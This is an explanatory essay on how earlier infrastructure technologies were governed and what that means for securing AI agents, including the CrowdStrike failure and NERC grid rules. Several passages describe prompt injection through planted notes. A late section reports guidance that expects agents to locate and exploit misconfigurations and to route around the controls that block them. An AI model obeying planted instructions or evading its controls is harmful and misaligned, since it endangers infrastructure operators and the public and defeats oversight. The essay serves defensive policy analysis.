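On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the Windows computers it protects. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, banks and hospitals were among those affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, one at a time.

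According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the file required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so tests had never exposed the mismatch. This file needed a specific value, so the program tried to read something that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It treated the faulty file as data rather than a new version, so the file went to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to stay behind. Five days later, the company promised to release such files in stages too and to give customers control over the timing. By 6 August, 18 days after the failure, it reported that it had added further stages and checks.

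CrowdStrike adopted staged releases without a regulator's order because it controlled every copy of the product, knew exactly what had gone wrong and was losing its customers' trust. NERC, by contrast, had to draft rules that many power companies would vote for and then carry out separately. A drawback of staged releases is that customers in the last stage wait longer for protection against new attacks.

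### How long each rollout took

Hardly any of these technologies has a definite start date, so the table measures each interval from the date that seems most comparable, then shows how the interval changes with another defensible date.

| Rollout | Start date, and why | Until first guidance or fix | Until a binding rule | With another start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked grid controls | May 2002: the regulator first asked for standards | 15 months (voluntary standard) | 5 years 8 months | From the blackout: guidance came a day earlier; binding rule after 4 years 5 months |
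| Smart meters | February 2009: subsidies became law | 18 months (NIST guidelines) | No general federal rule; grants carried conditions | From NIST's assignment in December 2007: guidance after 2 years 8 months |
| Electronic health records | February 2009: subsidies became law | 4 years 11 months (safety checklists) | 11 years 2 months (rule on contract clauses) | From the November 2011 report: 2 years 2 months; 8½ years |
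| Automatic security updates | July 2024: CrowdStrike's failure | 18 days (the vendor's own staged releases) | None; the vendor acted voluntarily | From McAfee's failure in April 2010: more than 14 years |
| AI agents | July 2025: California's grid operator was testing agents | 10 months (joint guidance of May 2026) | None specific to agents after 17 months | From September 2022, when prompt injection got its name: guidance after 3 years 8 months |

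By the main measure, guidance for agents came faster than guidance for meters, health records or grid controls. Counting the December 2025 guidance on AI in plants would cut the interval for agents to five months. But measured from when people first described the danger, guidance for agents took longer than guidance for meters and grid controls. The choice of start date can therefore support a claim that governments learn quickly or that they never learn.

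The end dates are not uniform either. Urgent Action 1200 set deadlines, with full compliance due by January 2005, but the May 2026 guidance sets none. The 2020 health rule settled only which clauses a vendor could enforce, while the eight grid standards covered much more. A short interval may therefore mean only that the document marking its end required little.

The long wait between guidance and a binding rule depends less on these choices. It lasted 4 years and 5 months for the grid and 6 years and 3 months for health records. Meters and automatic updates got no comparable federal rule. If agents followed the grid's schedule, US operators would have a binding rule in late 2030. A developer that replaces its model every six months would have done so about nine times by then. Two cases are too few to support a forecast, and the EU has already set a December 2027 date for binding rules on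 some AI in infrastructure. But an operator that waits for US rules will probably run agents for years without them.

Even voluntary guidance may struggle to keep up. People who discussed NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity raised, among other themes, the document's stability over time, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026).

### Are agents just another IT system?

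The four cases are useful to operators only if agents resemble the older software. ASD's ACSC and its partners hold that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", which run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over ordinary networks and face many of the usual threats. The agencies therefore want organisations to secure agents within existing frameworks, with familiar methods such as access management, monitoring and several layers of defence. An appendix lists the basic security an organisation should have before it uses agents.

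The May guidance and NIST's workshop report are closer than they seem, even though the report warns, in a line quoted by MeriTalk, that conventional response procedures "may fracture". The guidance also says that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems and that rules designed for human staff don't always suit them. NIST plans to revise its existing guide, and its October practices refer throughout to its older cybersecurity framework, according to National Law Review. Companies that wrote to NIST about agent security took a similar line. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds a consensus among them that NIST's identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

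Few people propose abandoning the old approach entirely, but opinions differ on how much of it still works. Thapa and colleagues say advanced AI now challenges four assumptions behind infrastructure security: that software behaves within known bounds, that networks are separate, that operators can see inside their components, and that decisions happen at human speed.

Three of these assumptions were already weak. Utilities gave up separate networks when they connected their control systems. Hospitals and CrowdStrike's customers relied on products they couldn't inspect. The 2003 blackout spread faster than people could respond. Only the assumption about bounded behaviour had mostly held, and the differences between AI agents and earlier software that are hardest to match with a precedent are differences in behaviour.

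### The claimed differences, one by one

AI agents can obey instructions from the wrong source when those instructions arrive as text, and older software had a similar weakness. Many grid controllers carried out any correctly formatted command from any machine that could reach them, without checking who had sent it. Engineers couldn't quickly replace thousands of controllers, so the 2008 standards made companies set up an electronic perimeter around critical equipment and guard the entry points. This works for controllers because very few outsiders have a reason to send them anything.

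The water company's agent has to read notes from outsiders to do its job, so a perimeter can't keep a planted instruction out. Web developers once had a similar problem with databases, which could run a visitor's text as a command. They solved it by sending commands and data separately, but LLMs have no equally reliable way to separate them. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the companies that wrote to NIST rejected the idea that "the model will refuse" counts as a safeguard. Limiting what the agent can do after it reads a planted instruction is an old method that still helps, but the four cases offer no real precedent for making the agent distinguish notes from commands.

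Investigators of ordinary software have also faced failures that they could not easily reproduce. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed because two processes tried to use the same data at the same moment. Its maker, GE, told the news site SecurityFocus in 2004 that the software had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault. That record was weaker evidence of reliability than it seemed.

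GE could find and remove that fault, after which the alarms worked as designed. Variation is part of how an LLM agent works, and even with less randomness the agent would still meet new wording every week. The 2008 order directed NERC to have companies document how their test systems differ from the live ones, as Mix and Brenton report. Documenting these differences is still good practice for agents, but even with a perfect copy of the live system, the water company would have to run the same task many times. Operators of the older software did not routinely need to repeat tests in this way.

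CrowdStrike's failure is a close precedent for agents whose models the developer changes. The company changed a product on its customers' machines, and customers who had chosen to delay updates found that the delay applied only to some kinds of change. An operator that keeps its agent on one model version could similarly find itself exposed if the vendor changed the agent's instructions or tools.

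Staged releases should help with agents too, but less than with conventional software. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines as soon as they loaded it, so a small first group would have exposed the problem within minutes. But if a new model makes a serious error in one task out of 1,000, and the first group of customers gives it 500 tasks, there is a 61% chance that no error occurs and the release goes ahead. An error that does occur could also be missed, because a wrong date in a repair schedule is much harder to notice than a blank screen. The first stage would have to last longer, and customers or the vendor would have to check the agent's work as well as whether it is running.

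**One model across many sectors.** In July 2024, airlines, banks and hospitals failed on the same day because they shared a supplier. According to Mix and Brenton, FERC's 2008 order did not address how the grid depends on other infrastructure. The risk of many sectors relying on one AI model therefore has a precedent, but no ready solution.

Agents may make a shared supplier harder to identify. A hospital knew whether it had bought CrowdStrike's product, but it may not know whether agents from three vendors all run on the same model. An operator can ask each vendor which model it uses and record the answers in one list. The ASD's ACSC guidance already points buyers to software bills of materials, which list a product's components. Text that misleads one agent may also mislead the others, so when an operator finds a weakness in one product, it is worth testing all of them for it.

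In the 2003 blackout, most of the failures spread across eight states and Ontario in under ten minutes, too fast for operators to coordinate a response by telephone. Power engineers have long relied on relays, which automatically disconnect a line when they detect a problem. Some relays made the blackout worse by disconnecting lines that were only overloaded, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Automatic limits on an agent could do similar harm if they stopped it partway through a job, such as while a pump was disassembled.

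Operators also need to feel free to act early. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation if they cut off some customers under approved guidelines to save the rest of the grid. A utility could promise the same protection to a control-room operator who stops an agent that turns out to have been working properly. That promise would be easier to keep, because stopping a scheduling agent for a morning disrupts far less than cutting power to a suburb.

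The strongest claims about speed concern attackers. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and security services to power companies, writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover from it. He still considers familiar measures essential, including network separation, least privilege and backups of known-safe settings. The speed of an operator's own agent is mostly a familiar problem in a new setting. Relays respond to current and voltage, which engineers can measure exactly. Operators have no equivalent way to measure whether an office agent is doing what its task allows, so they must set simpler triggers, such as a refused request.

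An AI agent that is blocked by a control may look for a way around it. Nothing in the four earlier rollouts behaved like this. A smart meter that is denied access does not try another route. National Law Review reports that the October practices tell organisations to design their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams can borrow methods they have long used against human intruders and dishonest employees, but they have not had to apply them to a scheduling tool they bought themselves. The advice is mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and an agent that can only read work orders has few ways to get around its controls.

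### When an operator cannot meet the rule

Most of what an operator needs to do to secure agents therefore has a precedent, and much of it is ordinary security work. But the older rollouts offer no tested way to get a model to separate instructions from the material it reads, or to judge software whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. Thapa and colleagues add that existing frameworks offer useful principles but little guidance on running vendor-controlled models securely in systems that can't stop.

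Rules for AI agents need to address prompt injection, even though no agent can be made immune to it today. FERC faced a similar problem in 2008 because some old equipment could not meet the new standards. It allowed exceptions for "technical feasibility" but ordered NERC to attach conditions to them. As Mix and Brenton summarise the order, a company has to write down what it will do instead and when it expects to comply. Senior management has to approve the exception, and outside auditors review it. A company that claims many exceptions can expect an earlier audit.

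The water company could use the same form for its agent, though no rule requires one. The company would record that it cannot stop the agent from obeying a planted note, so it instead lets the agent write only drafts and has the pump controller check every release. An executive would sign the record, and someone from a neighbouring utility could test whether the two limits work.

An exception like this can easily become permanent. FERC did not require a fixed end date, only an explanation if the company could not give one. For old equipment, the exception usually ended when the company replaced the equipment. Nobody can say when prompt injection will be fixed, so the company should review its exception whenever the agent gets a new permission. A limit that was enough when the agent drafted schedules may not be enough once it can release pumps.
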